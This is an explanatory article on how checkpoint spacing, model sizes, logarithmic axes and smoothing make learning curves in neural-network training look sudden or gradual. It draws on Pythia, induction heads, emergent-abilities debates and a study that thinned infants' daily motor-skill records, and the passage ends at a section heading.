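# How checkpoint spacing, the choice of model sizes and curve smoothing create or hide sudden changes in deep learning

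## Checkpoints, model sizes and plotted curves: what is measured and what counts as a sudden change

Deep learning is the training of neural networks, programs whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training usually begins with random weights and changes them slightly, thousands or millions of times, until the network does its task well. Researchers often ask whether a network acquired an ability suddenly or gradually. For most abilities, they lack a continuous record and must rely on a few dozen saved copies of the network, a handful of networks of different sizes, or a logged curve that software has smoothed. Any of these can make a slow change look like a jump, make a jump look gradual, or leave out a short event.

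### What a training run leaves behind

Much of the work on this question concerns language models, networks that predict how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch, a small portion of the training text. The training program then computes the loss, a number that is higher when the model gives less probability to the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. The aggregate loss is the loss averaged over all evaluated tokens or examples, and people watch its curve while a model trains.

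Logging that curve takes almost no extra computation. Testing for a particular ability, such as grammar or arithmetic, takes more because it requires running the model on a separate set of questions, so researchers tend to do it afterwards, on checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training. Checkpoint spacing is the number of steps or tokens between neighbouring evaluated checkpoints. Checkpoints that were saved but never evaluated don't count, because they add no points to the plot.

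In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues trained their small models for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens. They saved 200 checkpoints, one every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens. For their larger models, which had up to 13 billion weights, they had checkpoints at steps that doubled from 32 to 131,072, plus one or two at the end, for a total of 14 or 15 per model. The last doubling alone spans 65,536 steps, more than six times as many as a small model's entire training run, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the shape of a curve is harder to judge from so few points. The training procedure in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) combines the two approaches, with finely spaced checkpoints first and coarsely spaced ones later, which makes sense if most of the interesting change comes early but is risky if it does not.

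A training run also depends on chance, because the initial weights are random and the order of the data usually is too. A number called the seed determines these random choices, and training with the same settings but a different seed gives a somewhat different network. Large runs are expensive, so many published curves come from a single seed. For example, Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models with one run each.

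### Two axes

Researchers can study change over training time by comparing checkpoints of a single run. They can also study it across model size, the number of weights (or parameters), by comparing the finished members of a model family, which are models of different sizes built and trained by the same recipe. The best-known claims of sudden change are about model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance typically stays near random guessing up to some threshold, then rises well above chance. Each point on their plots is a separate model, and the horizontal axis is usually training compute, the amount of arithmetic used in training, which rises with model size in most of these families.

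A network in training passes through every state between two checkpoints, so researchers with enough records of the original run can restart from the earlier checkpoint and examine the states in between. This isn't possible along the model-size axis. To fill the gap between a model of 7 billion parameters and one of 13 billion, they would have to train a model of intermediate size from scratch, with its own random choices.

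The same formalism covers both axes, though. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, takes a sequence of models $M_s$, where $s$ can be scale, training time or some other parameter, and defines an ability as an average score:

$$A_s = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,m(M_s, x, y)\,].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of questions $x$ with correct answers $y$, and $m$ is the scoring rule, or metric. The definition includes the model sequence, the questions and the metric, so a claim like "the model suddenly learned arithmetic" is incomplete without all three.

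Whether a change looks sudden also depends on which quantity the curve tracks. In grokking, first reported on small algorithmic tasks, accuracy on unseen examples jumps long after the training loss has bottomed out. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) recounts that measures of the relevant circuit inside the network improve steadily before the jump.

### Sudden compared with what

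A transition is a change in a measured quantity that is fast compared with the training or scaling range around it. Many papers call this a "phase transition" or "phase change". The width of a transition is the stretch of training or scale over which the quantity goes from 10% to 90% of its total change. If accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, the total change is 40 points, and the width is the distance between the points where the curve crosses 54% and 86%.

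No one seriously claims that the curve literally breaks. *From Approximation to Emergence* requires every finite curve to be smooth, even for its "emergence candidates", and places the sharp change only in the limit that those curves approach. Jason Wei, first author of the emergent-abilities paper, later defended the idea in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He agrees there that it is unlikely that a model with 1,000,000 parameters would guess at random while one with 1,000,001 scores 90%. But he maintains that the flat part of the curve cannot be used to predict the rise that follows, which can be true even if the rise spans quite a wide range of model sizes.

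A change is sudden only relative to a stated scale, and the choice of scale can greatly affect how sudden it looks. Olsson and colleagues found that their models got sharply better at using earlier text to predict later text between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads, components that copy repeated patterns, formed. In their large models, that window starts 1 to 2% of the way into training and takes up about 1% of the run. In a run of 10 billion tokens, the length they used for their small models, a window of the same width would fill a quarter of the plot.

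The choice between a linear and a logarithmic axis has an even larger effect. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports a "phase transition" in Pythia-1B, a publicly released model with a billion parameters. Its accuracy on a test of subject–verb agreement rose from near chance (about 50%) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The full run was 286 billion tokens, so the change takes up only 1.4% of a linear axis. But the number of tokens grew 31-fold in that interval, so on a logarithmic axis from 128 million tokens to the end of the run, the same change covers about 45% of the width, and few people would call it sudden on sight.

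A curve with no sudden event in it can look like a transition on a linear axis. Suppose a loss falls as $t^{-1/2}$ while $t$ goes from 1 to 1,000. This is a power law, so its shape is the same at every scale. It completes 10% of its total fall by $t = 1.2$ and 90% by $t = 61$. The interval between those points covers about 6% of the range on a linear axis and 56% on a logarithmic one. Anyone who calls such a curve abrupt should therefore say which axis they mean.

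A transient is a change that appears and then goes away, such as a loss spike (a sudden rise in training loss, usually followed by recovery) or an ability that a model gains and later loses. Because the quantity ends up roughly where it started, measurements taken only before and after a transient can miss it.

### From the true curve to the plotted one

Let $f(t)$ be the value of the quantity at training step or model size $t$, whether or not anyone measured it there. Papers usually show $f$ after three operations.

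Someone first filters it, by averaging over many examples or by smoothing over neighbouring steps. With a plain moving average over the last $w$ steps, the result is

$$g(t) = \frac{1}{w}\int_{t-w}^{t} f(u)\,du.$$

Then someone samples $g$, reading it at a few points $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_n$. Finally, plotting software interpolates, which in practice means that it joins the points with straight lines:

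$$h(t) = g(t_i) + \frac{t-t_i}{t_{i+1}-t_i}\,\bigl(g(t_{i+1})-g(t_i)\bigr), \qquad t_i \le t \le t_{i+1}.$$

The viewer has $h$ and wants to know about $f$. Not every plot involves all three operations in full. A benchmark score at a checkpoint is an average over questions but involves no smoothing over time, whereas a logged loss curve may have a reading at every step and heavy smoothing applied afterwards. The order can change as well. Still, the picture is good enough to locate most of the trouble:

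- Filtering spreads a fast change over the width of the filter, and an average over many examples can level out jumps that happen at different times.
- Sampling discards whatever happens between two readings, including the whole of a short event and the whole course of a slow one.
- Interpolation draws a path that nobody measured, and it is easy to mistake the slope of a connecting line for the speed of the change.

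Suppose accuracy is flat until step 20,000, climbs evenly until step 40,000 and is flat afterward, and the network is evaluated at steps 0, 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000. The plotted curve is flat, then steep, then flat. A second network that made the entire gain within ten steps, around step 30,000, would produce the same four numbers. The data establish only a bracket, the interval between the last measurement before the change and the first one after it. The change could have taken any number of steps up to 20,000.

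A viewer can misread the steep piece in two ways. One is to take it for a jump when the first network produced it, and so find a false transition, which is a jump in the plotted data where the underlying change is gradual. The other is to take it for a steady climb when the second network produced it, and so miss a hidden transition, which is a real jump or transient that the plotted data do not show. A loss spike lasting 300 steps at step 45,000 would be hidden even more completely. The steep piece looks like a cliff on a plot that extends to step 1,000,000 but like a ramp on one that stops at 60,000, so which error is more likely depends partly on the length of the run.

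False transitions are also easier to correct than hidden ones, because a sceptic can see them in the plot and ask for more checkpoints. Published disputes probably overrepresent false transitions, since a plot that hides a transition gives readers no reason to look for one.

### What depends on the answer

Reports of sudden learning have shaped theories of how networks learn. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, and that networks learn the ones needed most often in the training data first. If those frequencies follow a power law, the aggregate loss also falls smoothly as a power law, even though each chunk may be learned abruptly. The theory was meant to explain both this smooth loss and the sudden appearance of new capabilities with scale. If coarse sampling produced many of the sudden appearances,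 they support the theory less than they seem to, but the evidence for smooth loss is unaffected.

Sudden changes also matter for safety. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that if a capability can appear after a small increase in scale or training time, tests on intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model. An undesired ability could then appear without warning. How serious this concern is depends on how narrow real transitions are, and checkpoints several billion tokens apart cannot show whether a change between them was abrupt or gradual.

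### Holding the metric fixed

The metric can create jumps independently of sampling or smoothing. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) pointed out in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that if a test counts an answer as right only when all five of its tokens are right, the score is roughly the fifth power of the accuracy per token. When accuracy per token rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59.

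This accounts for some reported jumps but not all, since Barez and colleagues list sharp transitions that researchers have observed in continuous metrics and in the losses on single examples. Checkpoint spacing, model sizes and smoothing have separate effects, which arise under any metric, even a continuous one. Isolating these effects requires keeping the metric the same while making the measurements denser or sparser.

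## Sparse checkpoints: how gaps in time turn gradual change into a jump and skip short events

Checkpoint spacing alone can decide whether a plot appears to show a jump. Suppose that a network's accuracy on some task, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, follows a logistic curve, the standard S-shape:

$$f(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-t_0)/s}}.$$

Here $t_0$ is the step at which accuracy is halfway up, and $s$ sets how long the rise takes. The curve passes 10% at $t_0 - s\ln 9$ and 90% at $t_0 + s\ln 9$, so its transition width is $2s\ln 9$, or about $4.39s$. If $s$ is 400 steps and $t_0$ is step 15,000, the width is about 1,760 steps.

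If a researcher evaluates this network every 10,000 steps, it scores about 0.000004 at step 10,000 and 0.999996 at step 20,000. On a test of 1,000 questions, it would almost certainly get every question wrong at step 10,000 and every question right at step 20,000. Evaluating it every 1,000 steps also gives scores of 0.08 at step 14,000, 0.50 at 15,000 and 0.92 at 16,000, so the change looks like a quick but ordinary climb.

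### What two readings establish

The table gives the scores of four such networks, all with their midpoint at step 15,000.

| Transition width (steps) | Step 10,000 | Step 14,000 | Step 15,000 | Step 16,000 | Step 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 176 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,758 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 4,394 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

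Someone with only the scores at steps 10,000 and 20,000 cannot tell the top three networks apart, and would need a fairly long test to distinguish the fourth. Even scores every 1,000 steps are not enough to tell a width of 18 steps from one of 176.

If one checkpoint reads below 10% of the total change, the next reads above 90%, and the curve does not reverse in between, the gap between the checkpoints sets an upper limit on the 10–90% transition width but no lower limit. Assuming a logistic curve tightens the upper limit. For example, if the first reading is at most 1% and the second at least 99%, the width is at most 48% of the gap.

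The result also depends on where the checkpoints happen to fall. If the width $w$ is shorter than the spacing $\Delta$, the chance that a checkpoint lands in the 10–90% stretch is $w/\Delta$. For a width of 1,758 steps and a spacing of 10,000, that chance is about 18%. In the other 82% of cases, accuracy would appear to jump from under 10% to over 90% between neighbouring checkpoints. To guarantee three checkpoints in that stretch, the spacing must be no more than a third of the width, or 586 steps.

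The date of a change is uncertain for the same reason. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* runs change-point tests, which look for the place in a series where its statistics shift, and interprets the checkpoint they identify as the training step of a qualitative transition. Its first checkpoints are at steps 100, 350 and 1,250, so a change dated to step 1,250 could have happened anywhere in the preceding 900 steps. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), which studies when the set of neurons behind a behaviour settles, has a stricter rule. It dates a crossing only if there is at least one checkpoint below the threshold before it and at least two checkpoints after it, and it does not date crossings in the last two checkpoints.

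A wide gap between measurements can also hide the order of events. *The Importance of Temporal Design* (Timmons and Preacher, 2015) describes a finding that adolescents tended to pass through separate stages of trying alcohol, tobacco and marijuana when data were collected monthly. In data collected every ten months, the separate tobacco stage disappeared, and adolescents seemed to try alcohol and tobacco at roughly the same time. Likewise, two abilities that first appear at the same checkpoint may have arisen thousands of steps apart, so the shared checkpoint is weak evidence that they arose together.

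### The chance of catching a short event

To catch a transient, a checkpoint has to fall inside it. Suppose that the transient lasts $d$ steps and is equally likely to start at any point in a gap of $\Delta$ steps. The next checkpoint catches it only if it starts during the last $d$ steps of the gap, so

$$P(\text{caught}) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{d}{\Delta}\right).$$

An event that lasts 300 steps has a 30% chance of being detected when checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and a 3% chance when they are 10,000 steps apart.

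Astronomers who look for exploding stars have worked through the same problem. Förster, López and colleagues (2010), in *Scheduling in targeted transient surveys and a new telescope for CHASE*, considered events that occur at a rate $R$ and stay visible for a time $\tau$. If a telescope returns to the same galaxy after a time $\Delta t$, it catches an expected $R\min(\Delta t, \tau)$ new events. Dividing this by $R\,\Delta t$, the number that occurred, gives the formula above. For events shorter than the gap, each visit contributes $R\tau$, however long ago the previous visit was. Similarly, in a training run, $n$ checkpoints catch any event that starts within a total of $nd$ steps, however the checkpoints are arranged, as long as they are more than $d$ steps apart. Checkpoints closer together partly duplicate each other.

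A single odd reading may be noise in the evaluation, so researchers usually want to see the event twice. The chance of two consecutive sightings is zero if $d$ is at most $\Delta$, then rises as $(d-\Delta)/\Delta$ and reaches certainty at $d = 2\Delta$. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, an event lasting 1,500 steps is certain to show up at least once but has only a 50% chance of showing up twice. *Theoretical Models of Optical Transients* (2017) uses a stricter requirement and applies a penalty for needing three data points, a number chosen for illustration.

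The duration $d$ depends partly on the observer, since an event is counted only while it stands out from the noise. A loss spike that jumps to a height $A$ and then decays exponentially with a time constant of $c$ steps stays above a threshold $\theta$ for $c\ln(A/\theta)$ steps. If $c$ is 100 and the spike starts at 20 times the threshold, it lasts 300 steps. A spike twice as high lasts only 69 steps longer, so it is only a little more likely to be detected. A checkpoint that catches the 300-step spike will record less than 22% of the peak half the time.

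### Even and doubling grids

All of this assumed evenly spaced checkpoints. Many studies instead use a doubling grid, with checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which covers a long run with few evaluations. The gap that begins at step $t$ is $t$ steps long, so the chance that a checkpoint falls within an event of fixed length shrinks as training goes on. For a 300-step event, this chance is 100% in every gap up to step 512, 59% in the next gap, 29% in the one after that, and 0.5% between steps 65,536 and 131,072.

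Saving checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to step 131,072, gives 18 checkpoints. If 300-step events are equally likely at any time in the run, these checkpoints catch about 2.2% of them. Eighteen evenly spaced checkpoints would catch 4.1%, because the early checkpoints in the doubling schedule are so close together that they often catch the same events. Catching every such event would take 437 checkpoints.

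The doubling grid does much better with early changes that last. In the Pythia-1B case from *Crosscoding Through Time*, accuracy on subject–verb agreement climbs over five doublings of the token count, so a doubling grid would place about five checkpoints within the climb, which ends at 4 billion tokens. Eighteen evenly spaced checkpoints would be about 16 billion tokens apart, so the first one after the start would come long after the climb had ended.

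But a change can take much less than five doublings. Olsson and colleagues found that their models' use of earlier text improved within a single doubling, from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Their small models had about 50 checkpoints in that window, while the doubling schedule they used for their large models puts only one or two there.

A doubling grid also makes identical changes look different depending on when they happen. With its midpoint at step 15,000, the 1,758-step transition appears as a jump from 0.00 at step 8,192 to 0.97 at step 16,384. If the midpoint were at step 1,500 instead, the values at steps 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 would be 0.08, 0.23, 0.80 and 1.00, which looks gradual. A researcher comparing several skills on such a grid could conclude that networks learn later skills more suddenly, even if every skill took the same number of steps. Plotting the results on the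 usual logarithmic axis would not expose the mistake, because that axis also makes later changes look more sudden.

*The Ignition Index* (2026) shows how sparse checkpoints limit a statistical test. It tracks an index of internal processing in two Pythia models at 19 checkpoints, with step numbers that roughly double each time and end at 32,000, 64,000 and 143,000. The last gap takes up 55% of the run. The study's change-point algorithm required at least three checkpoints in each segment. Three checkpoints span two steps at the start of training and 111,000 at the end. The algorithm found a change at step 256 in the smaller model, where the average index rose from about 40 to 66, and none in the larger one. Finding no change in the larger model is weak evidence against a brief change in the second half of training.

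Some transitions do not depend on a logarithmic axis. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked statistics of correct and incorrect words in the model's output on a linear training axis, and found a narrow band of training in which several of these measures shifted together. Detecting such a shift on a linear axis still requires measurements inside the band.

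### Thinning a daily record

The clearest experiment on sparse sampling comes from developmental psychology. For *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (2008), Adolph, Robinson and colleagues had the parents of 11 infants use a daily checklist to record which of 32 motor skills, such as sitting, crawling and walking, their child had performed to a fixed criterion. For standing, the criterion was balancing for at least three seconds without support. After discarding series with too many missing days, the researchers had 261 left, each tracking one skill in one infant.

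They then simulated sampling at intervals of 2 to 31 days by keeping only every second entry, every third, and so on up to every 31st. They filled each gap by carrying the last kept value forward. Because a monthly visit on the 1st can give a different picture from one on the 15th, they repeated this for every possible starting day.

In the daily records, only 41 of the 261 series (15.7%) were abrupt, with the skill absent up to one day and present from the next. In the other 220, infants lost and regained the skill repeatedly before it settled. These series switched between absent and present anywhere from 3 to 72 times, and about 13 times on average. One infant switched 21 times while learning to stand. Sparser sampling removed most of this:

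| Sampling interval | Mean number of switches, all series | Variable series that look like a single step | Mean error in onset age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 11.74 | 0% | 4.3 days |
| Weekly | 2.51 | 51.2% | 6.3 days |
| Monthly | 1.20 | 91.4% | 15.1 days |

With monthly sampling, 242 of the 261 series (92.7%) looked like steps. Once samples were two weeks apart, the infant with 21 switches was indistinguishable from one who had started standing one day and never stopped.

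Adolph and colleagues found that the number of switches detected fell as an inverse power of the sampling interval, so it dropped steeply at first and then levelled off. Adolph and Robinson (2011) later reported in *Sampling Development* that sampling every two days instead of every day cut sensitivity from 100% to 57%.

A crude model comes close to these results. In it, each series has one lasting switch plus some temporary ones, and the number of temporary switches detected is inversely proportional to the sampling interval. Starting from the average of 11.74 switches with daily sampling, the model gives $1 + 10.74/7 = 2.53$ for weekly sampling, against 2.51 in the experiment. For a 30-day interval it gives 1.36, slightly more than the 1.20 observed with monthly sampling. Doubling the interval therefore misses about half of the temporary switches that were still being detected, whatever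 the original interval.

It is awkward to date the onset of a skill that comes and goes. The researchers used a running total,

$$A_t = E_t + 0.8\,A_{t-1},$$

where $E_t$ is 1 on days when the infant performed the skill and 0 otherwise. The total can never exceed 5. They counted a skill as established once the total passed 75% of that ceiling, which takes seven days in a row starting from zero, and then traced the climb back to its beginning to find the onset. With a 30-day interval, 37.5% of the estimated onsets were wrong by more than two weeks, and the worst was wrong by 109 days. The errors leaned towards lateness. The share of late estimates rose from 19.5% at a two-day interval to 59% at 30 days, while early ones became no more common.

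Part of the error in the last column of the table comes from shuffling, not sampling. To obtain more series, the researchers shuffled the days within 14-day blocks. This alone moved the onsets by 4.3 days on average, so even the daily row has an error.

Adolph and colleagues think parents were more likely to hide real switches than to record false ones. A parent who overlooks a skill for one day adds two switches to the record, but a parent who saw the skill yesterday may tick the box again today, which would hide switches. They also cite a separate study in which experimenters' home visits largely agreed with parents' diaries. They attribute the daily switching to infants practising at the limit of their ability, so that their best performance meets the criterion on some days and misses it on others. If so, the underlying ability may have improved quite smoothly, and both the daily switching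 and the monthly step came from comparing it with a fixed threshold.

Networks can also cross a threshold more than once. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) measured accuracy every 100 steps in runs that showed grokking, and found that some fell back below 95% test accuracy long after first passing it. Its selection rule therefore uses the first crossing. A rule based only on current accuracy would have misclassified 47 late readings as coming from before the transition. Checkpoints every 10,000 steps would probably have missed most of these drops, and the runs would have appeared to cross the threshold once and stay above it.

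*Loss Knows Best* (2026) reports a neural-network experiment closer in design to the infant study. It looks for wrongly labelled video frames by averaging each frame's loss over 200 checkpoints, on the assumption that the loss stays high throughout training when a label is wrong. Its results are given as AUC, a score on which 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. On videos of surgery, using only every tenth checkpoint lowered the AUC from 92.0 to 85.7 for mislabelled frames, and from 78.5 to 52.3, barely better than chance, for frames in the wrong order.

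The study attributes the difference to how long the signal lasts, since mislabelling raises the loss over long stretches of training, while the effect of wrong order varies more from checkpoint to checkpoint. That fits the formula for short events, but missed events may not account for the whole drop, because an average over 20 checkpoints is also noisier than one over 200. A mixed schedule did well for the number of checkpoints it used. With every second checkpoint in the first quarter of training and every fifth after that, 55 checkpoints reached an AUC of 69.7 on wrongly ordered frames, compared with 70.8 for an even grid of 100.

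### When a gap creates a jump and when it removes one

Although sparse sampling made infants' motor skills look abrupt, it makes their growth look smooth. Standard growth charts show a continuous curve, but Adolph and Robinson say the charts are based on quarterly measurements. *Saltation and stasis* (1992) reported on 31 infants measured weekly, twice a week or, in three cases, daily. The infants grew in bursts of 0.5 to 2.5 centimetres, separated by 2 to 63 days with no measurable growth. According to Adolph and colleagues, weekly measurements still show the bursts but make them look fewer, larger and further apart.

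The growth finding is still disputed. *Patterns of human growth* (Heinrichs, Munson and colleagues, 1995) debated it in the journal *Science*, and the review *Interactions between Growth of Muscle and Stature* calls it contentious and puts growth in the first year at about 0.6 to 0.75 millimetres a day. If growth were smooth, a daily measurement would therefore have to detect a change of less than a millimetre in a moving infant. Only three infants were measured daily. The quarterly chart would look smooth whether or not growth comes in bursts. An infant growing at that rate gains about 6 centimetres in three months, so if growth does come in bursts, each gap contains several of them and their sizes partly average out.

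The two cases differ in what happens between measurements and in how the researcher scores it. Length is a graded quantity, so many small jumps within one gap add up to one moderate increase. A motor skill scored as present or absent has no intermediate values, so if it wavers for weeks within a gap, the plot shows only a single switch.

Joining readings of a graded quantity with straight lines can't exaggerate how fast it changed. By the mean value theorem, the slope of the line between two readings on a smooth curve equals the curve's slope at some point between them. The logistic curve from the start of this section has a maximum slope of 1/1,600 per step. The line drawn across a gap of 10,000 steps has a slope of 1/10,000 per step, about a sixth as steep, which makes the transition look slower than it was.

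Readers sometimes mistake a steep connecting line for a sudden change, but plotting choices can also create a false jump. Some plots hold each value constant until the next reading, as in the infant study, which draws a vertical step wherever the value changes. Others space the checkpoints equally along the axis regardless of the real gaps. Suppose accuracy rises at a steady rate from 0 at the start of training to 1 at step 131,072. On a doubling grid, the last three readings are 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00. Half of the total gain falls in the final interval, which is drawn no wider than the others, so the steady rise looks like a sudden late increase.

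Sparse sampling can also make a curve look straight. Chin, Vosoughi and colleagues recorded one child's speech in 36 sessions between the ages of 33 and 37 months, and counted three ways of expressing the future ("going to", "will" and "I'm a") in *How the Speechome Recorder Can Change Our Understanding of Developmental Trajectories*. In the full data, curves with one or two bends fitted best. When the researchers kept only monthly data, straight lines fitted best for all three. Four or five points can hardly justify a more complicated curve, so a straight line is close to the default result.

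### Why the sampling theorem gives little guidance

According to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, if a signal contains no frequency above $B$, readings taken at a rate greater than $2B$ determine it completely. Human hearing extends to about 20,000 cycles per second, so a digital recording needs more than 40,000 readings per second to preserve everything audible. For a training run, the equivalent condition is a checkpoint spacing below $1/(2B)$ steps, with $B$ in cycles per step.

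The rule of taking more than two readings per cycle is useful for something that repeats. If a score oscillates with a period of 1,100 steps and a researcher reads it every 1,000, the plot will show a false, slow wave with a period of 11,000 steps. Anyone who knows the true period can avoid this by following the rule.

The sampling theorem applies only to signals with a highest frequency, which rules out instantaneous jumps and events that are exactly zero outside a limited stretch of time. Adolph and Robinson reject the theorem for child development because the data are not strictly periodic waveforms, and Timmons and Preacher make a similar point about most psychological variables, but a signal doesn't have to repeat for the theorem to apply. The theorem also assumes evenly spaced readings without noise, and it reconstructs the signal from all of the readings at once instead of joining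 neighbours with straight lines.

The logistic curve has no highest frequency either, but its high frequencies are weak enough to allow a rough calculation. The frequency content of its slope, relative to the lowest frequencies, is

$$\frac{x}{\sinh x}, \qquad x = 2\pi^2 s f,$$

where $f$ is now the frequency in cycles per step. This falls to 1% at $x \approx 7.28$. If anything weaker is negligible, the theorem asks for a spacing of about 540 steps when $s = 400$. That is a little under a third of the transition width, close to the spacing that guarantees three readings on the slope. For a transition ten times as fast, the answer would be 54 steps. The calculation works only for someone who already knows the width, and the width is what the checkpoints were supposed to reveal.

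Adolph and Robinson call this a chicken-and-egg problem and advise sampling as finely as is practical. They see no risk of misinterpretation in taking too many readings, because researchers can thin or smooth a dense record later but can't recover what a sparse one missed.

Noise in test scores limits how much more closely spaced checkpoints can reveal. On a test of 500 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. At its steepest, the 1,758-step transition gains 6.2 points in 100 steps, enough to stand out between neighbouring checkpoints. In 10 steps it gains only 0.6 points, so tracking it at that spacing would take a much longer test or an average over several checkpoints.

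## Densely sampled model suites: what Pythia and its successors made visible, and what still falls between checkpoints

Before 2023, researchers had few public checkpoints for studying how large language models learn. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) counted one per model for GPT-2, GPT-3 and T5, two for OPT, eight for BLOOM and 30 for GPT-Neo. They used the lowest count in each family, because GPT-Neo, OPT and BLOOM offered extra checkpoints for only some model sizes. Their own family, Pythia, has 154 checkpoints for every model, and many later studies of training rely on it. It still has gaps, and the most awkward one is early in training.

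### The Pythia grid

Pythia originally had eight sizes: 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. Two smaller sizes, 14 million and 31 million, were added later. Biderman and colleagues trained each of the original eight twice, once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. On each version, all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order. Each step used 2,097,152 tokens, and each run lasted 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens.

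Pythia's checkpoints come from step 0, from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and from every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each thousand-step gap covers 2.1 billion tokens. A preliminary release lacked the early checkpoints, and the team added them when it retrained the suite.

The schedule therefore joins a doubling grid to an even one. From step 1,000 onwards, each gap covers only 0.7% of the run, which is very fine on a linear axis, but a change must still last 3,000 steps, or 6.3 billion tokens, to be certain of containing three checkpoints. Coverage is weakest between steps 1,000 and 2,000, where the two grids meet. This gap is as wide as any in the run on a linear axis and, because the amount of training doubles, as wide as those between the early checkpoints after step 0 on a logarithmic axis.

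The evenly spaced checkpoints are most useful for studying late events, especially when researchers know roughly when to look. The version of the Pile without near-duplicates has about 207 billion tokens, so the Pythia models trained on it begin a second pass around step 98,700. Checkpoints at steps 98,000 and 99,000 fall on either side of that point, whereas saving only at doubling steps would leave nothing between 65,536 and 131,072. Biderman and colleagues found no evidence that the second pass hurt benchmark scores.

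### Induction heads and the step-2,000 checkpoint

The best-known sudden change in language models, the formation of induction heads, happens close to the weak spot. Most current language models are transformers, whose attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Harriet Vane" and later has "Harriet" again, the head raises the probability of "Vane". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds information to each token about the token before it. The induction head can then find the token that followed "Harriet" last time and copy it.

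Olsson and colleagues measured how much models gained from context by comparing the loss on the 50th token of a text with the loss on the 500th. In small and large models alike, the difference rose from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot build the two-part mechanism behind induction heads, showed neither change. When the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models improved too. This is good evidence that induction heads and the improvement are linked, at least in small models.

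The evidence about how sudden the change was is much better for the small models than for the large ones. The small models changed at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. They had a checkpoint every 50 million tokens, so about 40 checkpoints cover the change, and coarse sampling can't have produced it. The large models had checkpoints only at each doubling of the token count. For the four smaller models in that group, the nearest checkpoints came after 2.15, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls inside the 1 to 3 billion window. Olsson and colleagues describe the shared timing of the two changes as "less surprising and weaker evidence" when there are only 15 points in time.

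Pythia has 154 checkpoints but covers this window no better. At 2,097,152 tokens per step, training reaches 2.5 billion tokens at about step 1,190 and 5 billion at about step 2,380, and the only checkpoint in between is at step 2,000. If induction heads formed over exactly that stretch, a plot would show a low value at step 1,000, an intermediate value at step 2,000 and the final level at step 3,000. If the window were instead 1 to 3 billion tokens, as in the small models, it would run from about step 480 to step 1,430 and contain the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000.

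This conversion assumes that a model's progress depends on how many tokens it has seen, which may not hold across training setups. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared Pythia with models that saw a quarter as many tokens per step. If the assumption held, those models should have needed four times as many steps to reach the same phase. They generally needed fewer steps than Pythia, and so less than a quarter of the tokens. These phases concern word statistics, not induction heads, but a fourfold error would move the window to steps 300 to 600 or 4,800 to 9,500.

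Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for induction heads directly in Pythia in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. In most of the models they studied, the heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. The checkpoint at step 1,000 comes at 2.1 billion tokens and the next at 4.2 billion, so the converted window was about right, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show much about how the heads formed within it.

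The same limit applies to behaviour that depends on repetition. In *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024) gave Pythia models a short story in which someone reads a list of three nouns, takes a break and reads the list again. They measured how much lower the loss on the nouns was the second time. This reduction first appeared after about 1 billion training tokens, and in the larger models it levelled off at about 4 billion. They call this a "sudden transition". In that range, they took measurements at three checkpoints, steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, which correspond to 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens.

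The rise takes about 1% of the run and about two doublings of the number of training steps, so it looks abrupt on a linear axis but fairly ordinary on a logarithmic one. In the two smallest models, it continued until roughly 20 billion tokens, around step 9,500. Many more checkpoints fall in that stretch, so the finding that small models learned this more slowly is better supported than any claim about how fast the larger models learned it.

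### Pythia's own phase change

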